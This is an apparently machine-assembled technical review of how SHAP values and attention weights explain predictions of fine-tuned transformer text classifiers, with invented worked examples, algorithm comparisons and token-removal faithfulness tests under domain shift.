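# Faithfulness of SHAP and attention explanations for transformer text classifiers under domain shift

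## The classifier, the two explanations and the change of domain

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or hate speech and other social media posts. Developers usually build one by taking a transformer, a neural network that has already learned about language from unlabelled text, and training it further on labelled examples. Such classifiers are accurate, but nobody can tell why they made a prediction by inspecting their hundred million or so parameters. Researchers instead explain single predictions with a token attribution, a list of scores for how much each token (a word or a piece of a word) mattered. Two common kinds of score are SHAP values, which are computed by masking words and measuring how the output changes, and attention weights, which the model already computes when it makes a prediction. Either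 can misrepresent how the model reached its prediction, and scores that are accurate on film reviews may be inaccurate on other texts.

### The fine-tuned encoder

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model from which most of the classifiers in this literature descend. BERT is an encoder, which turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the tokens to its left and right. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special token, [CLS], in front. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes, then updates the vectors in twelve successive layers. Each vector holds 768 numbers, and the whole network has 110 million parameters.

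Training has two stages. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts what they were. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with another special token, [MASK], replaces some of the others with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three treatments to reduce the mismatch with the second stage, fine-tuning, where [MASK] never occurs. The mismatch also matters for explanations, because SHAP and the tests that remove tokens commonly feed [MASK] to a fine-tuned classifier, which has not been trained on such input since pretraining.

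In fine-tuning, the vector that the last layer produces at the [CLS] position, *C*, goes into a small classification layer with one row of weights *w* for each class. The layer turns *C* into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(w_k · C) / Σ_j exp(w_j · C)

The model's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class. Unless otherwise stated, "confidence" refers to the class the model predicts. For two classes, the new layer adds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts all the other parameters. Before fine-tuning, *C* is not a meaningful summary of the sentence, as Devlin and colleagues point out. Each task gets its own copy of the model, so two classifiers can start from identical pretrained parameters and end up as different models. Studies of explanations also often use three later encoders, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, which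 differ from BERT in size, pretraining or the form of their attention. Developers fine-tune them in the same way.

### What the scores are supposed to show

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. A token's SHAP value is meant to show how much that token raised or lowered the output for one prediction. The values of all the tokens add up to the difference between the actual output and a base value, which is the output expected when no token is known. An attention explanation treats the attention weight from the [CLS] position to each token as a measure of how much that token mattered. These weights are usually taken from the last layer and averaged over its attention heads.

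Different attribution methods can give very different answers about which words led to a prediction, although readers tend to treat any one method's list as the answer. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four attribution methods on one BERT prediction about a sentence from a film review. The token "eastwood" received the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from the fourth. None of the four was SHAP or attention, but the difficulty is general. A developer who suspects that the classifier has learned to associate certain actors with positive reviews cannot use these scores to check without some way of telling which method is right about the model.

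### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Film reviews supply a real case in which a faithful explanation can look implausible. Reviews on IMDb often contain a rating such as "7 / 10". Bastings and colleagues cite two earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDb learn largely to ignore the rest of the review when such a rating is present. One comes from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), which describes a method that searches for small edits that change a classifier's prediction. Among 902 very small edits to IMDb reviews, those that pushed the prediction towards "positive" tended to remove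 low ratings and insert high ones, and those that pushed it towards "negative" did the reverse. In one example, the prediction turned negative although the edited text was still overwhelmingly positive. For such a model, a faithful attribution puts nearly all the weight on "7" and "10", even though this looks less sensible than wrongly highlighting "excellent" and "moving".

Asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg extend this to tests of whether people work better with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is correct and random punctuation when it is incorrect. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*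 (2020) accordingly measures faithfulness separately from agreement with the words that human annotators marked.

One weakness of this definition is that there is no standard account of a model's "reasoning process", so every test of faithfulness measures a stand-in for it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. They also expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and must leave something out. They ask instead for a graded notion, under which a method can be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. The graded notion is the useful one here because it allows a method to be more faithful in one domain than in another.

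### What changes when the domain changes

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on unfamiliar data, finds no precise definition of "domain" and uses the word for collections of texts that differ in topic or style. It describes more exactly what can change between two datasets of texts *x* with labels *y*: p(x), which texts occur and how often, and p(y|x), which label belongs to a given text.

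If only p(x) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, the texts are worded differently but the task is the same. Moving from film reviews to restaurant reviews, both labelled "positive" or "negative", is roughly such a case. If p(y|x) changes, the same text should get a different label. This can happen within one task, since "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. The change is more drastic when the task itself is new, since a sentence labelled negative in sentiment classification may be labelled positive, meaning toxic, in toxicity detection. The review calls it a full shift when p(x) and p(y|x) change together.

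The review uses "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), but other authors use the term differently. In the 2021 thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, it means that the classes become more or less frequent while the texts typical of each class stay the same. "Change of wording" and "change of task or labels" are clumsier terms but less likely to be misunderstood.

Real datasets seldom differ only in wording. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains single sentences with sentiment scores on a five-point scale, and researchers who want two classes usually drop the neutral ones. Yelp labels come from the star ratings in customer reviews, and at least one study counts three stars as positive. A lukewarm text may therefore be positive on Yelp but excluded from the two-class Treebank, even though both tasks are called sentiment classification.

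### One model on new texts, or two models side by side

In a transfer test, researchers train a classifier on one domain and test it, unchanged, on another. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022), mentioned above for its treatment of Yelp, is a model example. Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT-base on one review dataset at a time, then explained its predictions on that dataset's test set (in-domain) and on the test sets of two others (out-of-domain). The classifier trained on the Treebank reached an F1 score, an accuracy-like measure out of 100, of 90.1 on the Treebank test set, 84.3 on IMDb and 87.9 on Yelp.

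Because the model's parameters stay fixed, a transfer test can show whether its explanations remain faithful on unfamiliar texts. Anyone who deploys a classifier faces the same situation. However, predictions change more easily for some texts than for others, whichever tokens are removed, so raw removal scores from different domains are not directly comparable. The test also needs the same classes in both domains. A film-review classifier has no output for "hate speech", and when the task changes, researchers generally have to fine-tune the model again or add new parameters.

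In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) fine-tuned two separate copies each of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, one on IMDb reviews with sentiment labels and the other on Twitter posts with hate-speech labels. The two datasets differ in wording, average length (231 tokens against 21), task, label meaning and class balance. They ran the removal test on each copy using only texts from its own dataset.

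Separate fine-tuning makes it possible to run the same sentence through both copies and check whether a method ranks its tokens in the same order. Firmawan and Darnoto wrote 50 neutral sentences for this comparison, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." The comparison gives evidence about how far the training data determine which tokens a model uses. It does not test how well the explanations of a review classifier hold up on tweets, because the study never runs a review classifier on tweets.

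The paper mixes up the two designs, which is easy to do, when it describes accuracy as falling once models are "transferred" from IMDb to hate speech. BERT's accuracies of 92.8% on IMDb and 87.4% on hate speech come from two copies of the model, each fine-tuned and tested on its own dataset. The gap therefore reflects two different classification problems, not a loss in transfer. In the terms of *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a transfer test has a shift between the fine-tuning data and the test data. Separate fine-tuning instead has the shift earlier, between the pretraining data and each fine-tuning set.

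Models can be fine-tuned separately on different datasets for the same task. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) compares word scores across four datasets with similar semantics and reports strong correlations between them for every attribution method tested. This suggests separating changes of task from changes of wording. Comparing sentiment on IMDb with hate speech on Twitter changes both, so if the word rankings diverge, the design cannot show which change is responsible.

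Chance in training may also affect the explanations. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives two somewhat different classifiers, because the random seed sets the order of the examples, the starting weights of the classification layer and which units the program switches off during training. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* retrained with a different initialisation and found a limited effect on the scores, larger for longer sentences. Two later studies test this more thoroughly. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tunes CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts, keeps the models whose accuracies do not differ significantly, and correlates their explanations of the same text. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) does much the same in English with 200 copies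 of RoBERTa, but uses only texts for which all the selected models predict the same label.

A comparison between domains needs a control that compares models trained on the same domain with different seeds. If two such film-review models correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.6 between a film-review model and a hate-speech model suggests that the domain makes a difference. If they correlate at only 0.65, the seed alone could explain most of the disagreement. Firmawan and Darnoto fixed the seed at 42 throughout, so their study has no same-domain correlation to use as a baseline.

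### A three-word example

The following example, which is entirely invented, illustrates the arithmetic of the two methods. The classifier labels the text "not bad film" as either "positive" or "negative". The first table gives its confidence in "positive" when [MASK] replaces every token except those listed on the left.

| Tokens left unmasked | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
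| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.20 |
| film | 0.50 |
| not, bad | 0.80 |
| not, film | 0.40 |
| bad, film | 0.20 |
| not, bad, film | 0.80 |

The second table gives the attention scores of the three tokens when the model receives the full text. The example leaves out the attention a real model would also place on special tokens such as [CLS] itself.

| Token | Attention score |
|---|---|
| film | 0.50 |
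| bad | 0.30 |
| not | 0.20 |

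## How attention weights and SHAP values score tokens

The attention scores for "not bad film" come from one run of the classifier on the full text. The eight confidences in the other table come from eight runs, seven of them on copies with masked tokens. Attention scores and SHAP values both depend on choices that change the token ranking, and many papers describe these choices in only a line or two.

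### How a layer computes attention

Each layer of an encoder updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other positions. The layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and uses the softmax function to turn the results into weights that add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d_k)

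In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) write the same computation for all tokens at once as softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k). Each query and key vector has d_k entries, which is 64 in BERT-base. If the scaled products for three tokens were 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token *i* is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

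BERT-base computes attention twelve times in parallel in every layer, with different learned matrices each time. Each of these computations is called an attention head, so twelve layers of twelve heads produce 144 tables of weights for one text. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, adds the token's old vector back (the residual connection) and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. An attention weight therefore sets how much a value vector contributes to a head's output, but not what the vector contains or what the network later does with it. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention explains predictions.

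### From 144 tables to one score per token

Because the classification layer takes only the final [CLS] vector as input, the usual method starts from the last layer's [CLS] row, which holds the attention weights from [CLS] to every token. It averages this row over the heads, drops the special tokens, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and merges the pieces of any word the tokenizer split.

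Suppose the invented classifier has only two heads in its last layer. This example also includes the special tokens that the earlier table left out, such as [SEP], which BERT's tokenizer places at the end of a text.

| [CLS] row of the last layer | [CLS] | not | bad | film | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
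| Average | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Special tokens dropped, rest rescaled | – | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | – |

The last row matches the attention scores given earlier. It doesn't show that 60% of the attention went to special tokens or that the two heads disagree. Head A ranks "bad" first and "film" last of the three words, while head B ranks "film" far ahead of the others. The average follows head B because head B's weights are more extreme.

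Heads in a real model differ more systematically. Eggen and colleagues summarise earlier work on BERT in which some heads attended to a fixed offset, such as the next token, and others to one particular grammatical relation. No single head captured several relations. Averaging over heads weights them all equally, whether or not they are relevant to the classification.

Attention scores also depend on which layers they come from. Eggen and colleagues summarise another study, which found that in a transformer language model, early layers attend mostly by position, middle layers line up best with grammatical relations, and deeper layers capture longer-distance relationships. For their own scores, they average attention over all layers and heads instead of using only the last layer. The two methods could rank the tokens in a text differently, though both would be labelled attention-based in a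 results table.

The [CLS] row of an attention matrix contains the weights from [CLS] to each token, whereas a token's column contains the weights from every position to that token. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row affects the prediction, because the classification layer reads only the [CLS] vector. If we add up a token's column in that layer to measure the attention it received, the total consists mostly of weights that could take any value without changing the output.

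A word's score also depends on how the user combines the scores of its pieces. If the tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with scores of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02, the word scores 0.12 by addition, 0.06 by taking the largest and 0.04 by averaging. A one-piece neighbour with a score of 0.08 ranks below "unwatchable" only under addition, which favours rare and long words.

### Scaled attention

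Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. They are also the same whichever class the user asks about. Scaled attention addresses both problems by multiplying each weight by a gradient, which measures how fast the output for a class changes as that weight increases. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) applies eight explanation methods to BERT, counting plain attention and scaled attention separately.

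Eggen and colleagues give a reason for multiplying the two quantities. Let *g* be the model's output for one class before the softmax, considered as a function of one head's table of weights *A*. A first-order Taylor approximation around a table of zeros gives

g(A) ≈ Σ_i Σ_j A_ij × ∂g/∂A_ij

Each product estimates how much the output would fall if that weight were set to zero. In the invented example, suppose the gradients of the confidence in "positive" are 0.90 for the weight on "not", −0.50 for "bad" and 0.02 for "film". The scaled scores are then 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 for "not", −0.15 for "bad" and 0.01 for "film". "Film" has the highest attention weight but the scaled score closest to zero, because the output hardly depends on that weight.

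Versions of scaled attention differ in how they handle negative gradients. Eggen and colleagues follow an earlier method, Grad-SAM, and set them to zero before multiplying, to keep only contributions that promote the class. "Bad" would then score 0.00, slightly below "film", even though more attention to "bad" would lower the output considerably.

The approximation is also rough. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but a fall from 0.50 to zero is large. And because the weights in a row must add up to 1, one weight cannot fall in the real model without others rising. The gradient with respect to a single weight does not account for this.

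### Attention rollout and attention flow

In BERT-base, the eleven layers before the last mix information from "not" and "bad" into the vector at the position of "film". A last-layer attention weight on that position may therefore reflect any of the three words. Attention rollout and attention flow are meant to trace the weights back through the layers to the original tokens.

Rollout does so by multiplying tables. In each layer *l*, the user averages the attention tables over the heads and mixes the result in equal parts with the identity matrix *I*, in which every position attends only to itself. This stands for the residual connection, which carries each token's old vector forward. The user then multiplies the mixed tables from the last layer *L* back to the first:

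Â_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

R = Â_L × … × Â_2 × Â_1

The [CLS] row of *R* gives the scores. Suppose that, after mixing, [CLS] takes 0.4 from the position of "film" in the last layer, and that position takes 0.5 from "bad" one layer earlier. This route adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the score of "bad". Rollout sums these products over every route from a token to [CLS]. The equal split is a convention, since the actual share of the old vector varies across layers and tokens.

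Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. It uses a maximum-flow algorithm to find the most that could flow from each token to [CLS] without exceeding any pipe's capacity. The route from "bad" through "film" could carry 0.4, the capacity of its narrower pipe, if no other route uses that pipe. Solving a maximum-flow problem for every token takes far more computation than multiplying twelve tables.

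Both methods correct for the mixing of tokens, but neither uses the value vectors or the feed-forward networks. Their scores are still never negative and are the same for every class.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where a Shapley value is one player's fair share of a payoff that several players have earned together. Here the players are the *n* tokens of the text, which form the set *N*. The payoff v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in the subset *S* stay unmasked. The SHAP value of token *i* is

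φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the output when token *i* joins the tokens in *S*. The first bracket is the weight of that change in the average, and it depends only on how many tokens *S* contains. With three tokens, the weight is 1/3 when no other token is present, 1/6 for each case with one other token, and 1/3 when both are present. The confidences for "not bad film" give these changes:

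| Token added | To no other token (weight 1/3) | To one other token (weight 1/6 each) | To both other tokens (weight 1/3) | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.10 | +0.60 with "bad", −0.10 with "film" | +0.60 | 0.25 |
| bad | −0.30 | +0.40 with "not", −0.30 with "film" | +0.40 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.00 | 0.00 with "not", 0.00 with "bad" | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For "not", the sum is −0.10/3 + 0.60/6 − 0.10/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.25. Unmasking the tokens one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the changes from unmasking "not" gives the same number. In half of the orders, "bad" is unmasked before "not", and unmasking "not" then raises the confidence by 0.60. In the other half, unmasking "not" lowers it by 0.10, so the average change is 0.25.

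The SHAP value for "bad" is small and positive because it averages the word's effect over different combinations of the other tokens. On its own, "bad" lowers the confidence from 0.50 to 0.20, but when "not" is present, adding "bad" raises it from 0.40 to 0.80. SHAP ranks the three tokens in the reverse order of their attention scores.

### What singles the formula out

Eggen and colleagues note that the Shapley value is provably the only way to divide a payoff while satisfying four particular properties. The invented example shows what these properties mean for text.

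SHAP values add up to the output minus the base value, here 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.00 = 0.80 − 0.50. This property is called efficiency. Under the null-player property, a token that never changes the output gets zero, as "film" does. Symmetry gives equal values to two tokens that have the same effect in every context. Linearity applies to sums of outputs. For example, if a developer averages the probabilities of two classifiers, the SHAP values for the result are the averages of the two classifiers' values. Linearity also explains why the values for "negative" are −0.25, −0.05 and 0.00. The confidence in "negative" is 1 minus the confidence in "positive", so every change has the opposite sign.

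All four properties hold for any payoff, so a score can be a Shapley value without measuring a token's effect on the prediction. For example, Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, although raw attention weights cannot be. The payoff in that proof is the amount of flow through the attention graph, not the classifier's confidence.

Eggen and colleagues put attention into the Shapley formula to avoid running the model on many masked texts. In the simplest version, the payoff of a set of tokens is the sum of their gradient-scaled attention weights in the [CLS] row. Each token adds the same amount to every set it joins, so its Shapley value is just its own scaled weight, and is only as faithful as that weight. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that values computed from an attention-based payoff reflect the model only as far as that payoff does.

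### What replaces a masked token

SHAP needs something to put in place of each hidden token, even when the payoff is the classifier's own output. According to the documentation of the SHAP library, the Python package that most researchers use to compute SHAP values, the default is the tokenizer's mask token, or "..." if the tokenizer has none. The library can also replace a whole run of hidden tokens with one mask. It makes a single masked text for each subset and does not average over possible replacements, so the "expected" output when a token is unknown is the output of one run with the mask in its place.

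The importance SHAP assigns to a word can depend heavily on what replaces the word when it is hidden. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an official example, explains a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For "I like this movie." the model's log-odds in favour of "positive" are 5.16, a probability of 0.994. Replacing "like this" with two [MASK] tokens lowers the log-odds to 0.60 and the probability to about 0.65. Replacing the same two words with a single "..." lowers the log-odds only to 4.22 and the probability to about 0.986.

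The scale of the output also affects the ranking. Log-odds stretch out differences near 0 and 1, which probabilities compress. In one of the film reviews in the example, "Worth" has the largest value on the probability scale, at 0.164, while a later "but" gets −0.114. On the log-odds scale, "but" has the largest absolute value, at −1.739, compared with 1.247 for "Worth". SHAP values sum correctly on either scale, although the example recommends log-odds because probabilities do not add and claims that the change makes the values sum correctly. For the other review shown, the probability-scale values add up to 0.487, the difference between the base value of 0.437 and the output of 0.924. Log-odds may still be the better choice for texts on which the model is nearly certain, but two studies of the same model can rank tokens differently just because they use different scales.

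### Too many subsets

Three tokens have eight subsets, but 21 tokens, the average length of the hate-speech posts that Firmawan and Darnoto used, have 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. A classifier that handles a thousand texts per second would need 35 minutes to compute exact SHAP values for one post. Their film reviews average 231 tokens, and a text of that length has a 70-digit number of subsets. SHAP values for text are therefore nearly always estimates from a small sample of masked copies.

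KernelSHAP turns the estimation into a regression. It looks for the straight-line formula that best predicts the model's output from which tokens are present:

output ≈ φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + … + φ_n z_n

Each z is 1 if the token is unmasked and 0 if it is masked. KernelSHAP draws a sample of subsets, runs the model on the corresponding masked texts, and fits the coefficients by weighted least squares. The weight of a subset with *s* of the *n* tokens is

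k(n, s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For the empty set and the full text the weight is infinite, so the fit must reproduce the base value and the actual prediction exactly. With 21 tokens, a subset that contains just one of them has a weight of 1/21, while a subset with ten has a weight of about one in two million. Subsets with almost all or almost none of the tokens are the most informative about single tokens, and there are few enough of them to run.

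With these weights, and with all subsets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For "not bad film", every subset of one or two tokens happens to have a weight of 1/3, and the regression gives 0.25, 0.05 and 0.00. The fitted line still describes the classifier poorly. It predicts a confidence of 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 for "bad" alone, but the classifier's actual confidence is 0.20. One number per token cannot represent how "not" reverses the meaning of "bad", however many subsets the user runs.

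SHAP values can also be estimated by sampling token orders. The Permutation explainer in the shap library unmasks the tokens one by one in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages the two changes in confidence for each token. According to the SHAP documentation, one such forward and reverse pass is exact for models whose tokens interact only in pairs, as in "Not bad film". In the order "not", "bad", "film", the changes are −0.10, 0.40 and 0.00. In reverse, adding "film" changes nothing, adding "bad" lowers the confidence by 0.30, and adding "not" raises it by 0.60. The averages are the exact SHAP values. Longer texts with more complex interactions need many random orders, and the estimates vary somewhat from one sample to another.

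### The Partition explainer

The Partition explainer needs fewer model runs because it treats neighbouring tokens as a group. It starts from a tree that joins tokens into small groups and small groups into larger ones, up to the whole text. At the top, it treats the two largest groups as two players and divides the change in output between them. It then divides each group's share between the two smaller groups inside it, and continues down the tree. Because it only considers subsets that fit these groups, it can skip most of the 2ⁿ combinations. According to the SHAP documentation, a complete run takes on the order of *n*² model runs when the tree is balanced. For 21 tokens, this means hundreds of model runs instead of two million.

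The results are Owen values, which are Shapley values for a game in which players act in groups. When groups contain smaller groups, the results are recursive Owen values, as SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains, and some authors call these Winter values. Owen values and ordinary Shapley values are identical for linear models, but they can differ for a fine-tuned transformer because it is not linear.

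Scores computed with the tree can differ from Shapley values when three or more tokens interact. For example, a classifier's confidence in "positive" might be 0.20 for "not very good", but 0.50 whenever at least one of the three words is masked. The words have identical roles, so the Shapley formula gives each of them −0.10. If the tree groups "very" with "good", the top level splits the fall of 0.30 equally between "not" and the group, giving −0.15 to each. The next level splits the group's share equally, giving −0.075 to each word. "Not" is then twice as important as either of the other words, purely because of the tree. For "not bad film", every grouping gives 0.25, 0.05 and 0.00, because only two of its tokens interact.

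Grouping can also help because masking one word of a fixed phrase, such as "kick style", produces text that no one would write, and the model's response to it may be uninformative. A group's total credit does not depend on how its members would behave if the explainer split them. Any gain in faithfulness depends on whether the groups match how the model combines words, which the explainer does not check.

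A limit on the number of model runs introduces a further approximation. If the explainer reaches the limit before it has divided a group of tokens, it splits the group's score equally among them. In the official sentiment example, the nine tokens of "am willing to put up with a lot." share 0.016, or less than 0.002 each. On the log-odds scale, the four tokens of "it is to good" share a score of 1.448, although on the probability scale the explainer had separated "it is" from "to good". These ties affect any comparison of rankings, and they don't show whether the model treats the words alike.

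### Which algorithm shap.Explainer runs on text

Users of the SHAP library typically compute SHAP values by passing a model to shap.Explainer, which the documentation describes as a common interface to several algorithms. Its default setting, "auto", selects the Partition explainer for text. In an older copy of the source file *_explainer.py*, this happens whenever the masker supplies a grouping of the tokens. According to *Partition explainer*, a notebook from an earlier version of the documentation, this explainer is the default only for text and images, while tabular data gets the Exact or Permutation explainer. The current sentiment example specifies no algorithm, and its progress bar reads "PartitionExplainer". Explaining 20 reviews, each cut to 500 characters, took about two and a half minutes on the computer used in that example.

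The shap library provides KernelSHAP through a separate function, not as an option of shap.Explainer, so a study that used shap.Explainer on text did not use KernelSHAP, even if its methods section names it. The exact Shapley formula, which papers usually print, does not identify the algorithm used, because every algorithm in the library estimates that formula or a variant of it.

Toolkits that build on the library can hide the difference further. ferret, a package for comparing explanations of text classifiers, labels its method "Partition SHAP", but *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar toolkit that labels its results simply "SHAP", although the text identifies the method as Partition SHAP. The paper describes Partition SHAP as a variant that is faster because it exploits the independence of features. This is nearly the opposite of the library's account, in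 which the method groups features because they depend on one another.

In *SyntaxShap*, Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) compared the Partition explainer with an estimate from random orders. They explained which words led two text-generating models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, to predict the next token of a sentence. For each method, they kept the top-ranked half of the words and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens changed, so a lower score is better. On a dataset of general statements, GPT-2 scored 0.546 with the Partition explainer, 0.283 with random orders and 0.572 with random word scores. The corresponding scores for Mistral 7B were 0.708, 0.786 and 0.711. The Partition explainer was barely better than chance on both models, while random orders did much better than chance on GPT-2 and worse than chance on Mistral 7B.

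The comparison does not carry over directly to classifiers. The sentences had 5 to 15 tokens, the task was to predict a word rather than a class, and Amara and colleagues took the two methods from different software libraries. The comparison does show that two estimates of nominally the same quantity can differ widely, and that neither can safely replace the other by default. A study that reports results for "SHAP" should therefore name the algorithm, the replacement for masked tokens, the output scale and the limit on model runs.

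### GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP

Some methods named SHAP compare a text's embeddings with a baseline, such as vectors of zeros, rather than masking tokens and comparing the outputs with and without them. The embeddings are the vectors of 768 numbers that represent the tokens at the input to BERT's first layer.

GradientSHAP, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, computes gradients of the output at randomly selected points between the input and baselines drawn from a distribution. At each point, it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the baseline. It averages these products over the points and sums them across the 768 embedding dimensions to get one score for the token. Most of the points lie between the embeddings of real words and don't correspond to any text.

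An invented example shows how this can lead to different scores from masking. Suppose a model's output is x²y, where *x* and *y* represent two tokens and run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at their actual values. Masking-based SHAP uses only the values 0 and 1. The output is 1 when both tokens are present and 0 otherwise, so each token scores 1/2. GradientSHAP with a zero baseline also uses the values in between. When both inputs equal *t*, the gradients are 2t² for *x* and t² for *y*. Averaging these over *t* from 0 to 1 gives *x* a score of 2/3 and *y* a score of 1/3. Both methods' scores add up to the full output of 1, but they differ because only GradientSHAP depends on how the model behaves between 0 and 1.

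DeepLiftSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that records every neuron's activation for the actual text and for a reference input. DeepLIFT then passes the difference in output back through the layers by fixed rules to give each token a score. DeepLiftSHAP averages these scores over several references. With only one reference, such as the zero embeddings that Zhao and colleagues use for DeepLIFT, the two methods would give the same scores.

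The GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP approximations are fast because they replace hundreds of masked runs with a few backward passes through the network. They also avoid the strange sentences that masking produces, but the zero vectors and points between word embeddings they use instead are no closer to the model's fine-tuning data. A poor result for either method is therefore weak evidence about masking-based SHAP, and vice versa.

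The table below compares the methods for one text of *n* tokens. A forward run produces a prediction, and a backward run computes gradients or passes differences back from the output.

| Method | Can scores be negative? | Specific to a class? | Model runs for one text | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | No | No | 1 forward | Attention weights |
| Scaled attention | Yes, unless the user sets negative gradients to zero | Yes | 1 forward, 1 backward | Attention weights and gradients |
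| Attention rollout | No | No | 1 forward | Attention weights of all layers |
| Attention flow | No | No | 1 forward, plus a maximum-flow calculation for each token | Attention weights of all layers |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ forward | Outputs only |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | Yes | As many forward runs as the user allows | Outputs only |
| Partition explainer | Yes | Yes | On the order of n² forward, or fewer under a limit | Outputs only |
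| GradientSHAP | Yes | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward per sampled point | Embeddings and gradients |
| DeepLiftSHAP | Yes | Yes | 1 forward for the text, then 1 forward and 1 backward per reference | Embeddings and all activations |

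## Testing an explanation by removing tokens

SHAP ranks the tokens of "not bad film" in the order "not", "bad", "film", and attention ranks them in reverse order. A token-removal test can compare the two rankings without relying on people to judge which looks more sensible. The test masks or deletes the tokens that a method ranks highest and runs the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those tokens, its confidence should fall. However, the result also depends on how many tokens the test removes, what replaces them, and how much the confidence would have fallen if other tokens had been removed.

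### From a ranking to a score

For each text, the tester ranks the tokens by their scores, removes the top *k*, runs the classifier on what remains and records the change in confidence. The confidence always refers to the class predicted for the full text, even if the prediction flips. Let f(x) be the confidence on the full text *x*, r_k the *k* top-ranked tokens, and x∖r_k the text without them. Over *N* texts,

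mean absolute change at k = (1/N) Σ_x | f(x) − f(x∖r_k) |

Comprehensiveness keeps the sign, so only a fall in confidence counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency turns the procedure round. The tester keeps only the top-ranked tokens and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. For one text,

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x∖r_k)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r_k)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, although some authors reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. The confidences for "not bad film" give these results:

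| k | Method | Top-ranked tokens | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SHAP | not | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Attention | film | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | SHAP | not, bad | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Attention | film, bad | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

At *k* = 1, SHAP has the higher comprehensiveness, 0.60 against 0.00, but at *k* = 2 attention scores higher, 0.40 against 0.30. Masking SHAP's top two tokens, "not" and "bad", removes both the criticism and its reversal, so confidence falls only to 0.50. Masking attention's top two, "film" and "bad", leaves "not" on its own, and confidence falls to 0.40. On sufficiency, attention is better at *k* = 1 and SHAP is better at *k* = 2. The same two rankings can therefore favor either method when only one *k* and one metric are reported.

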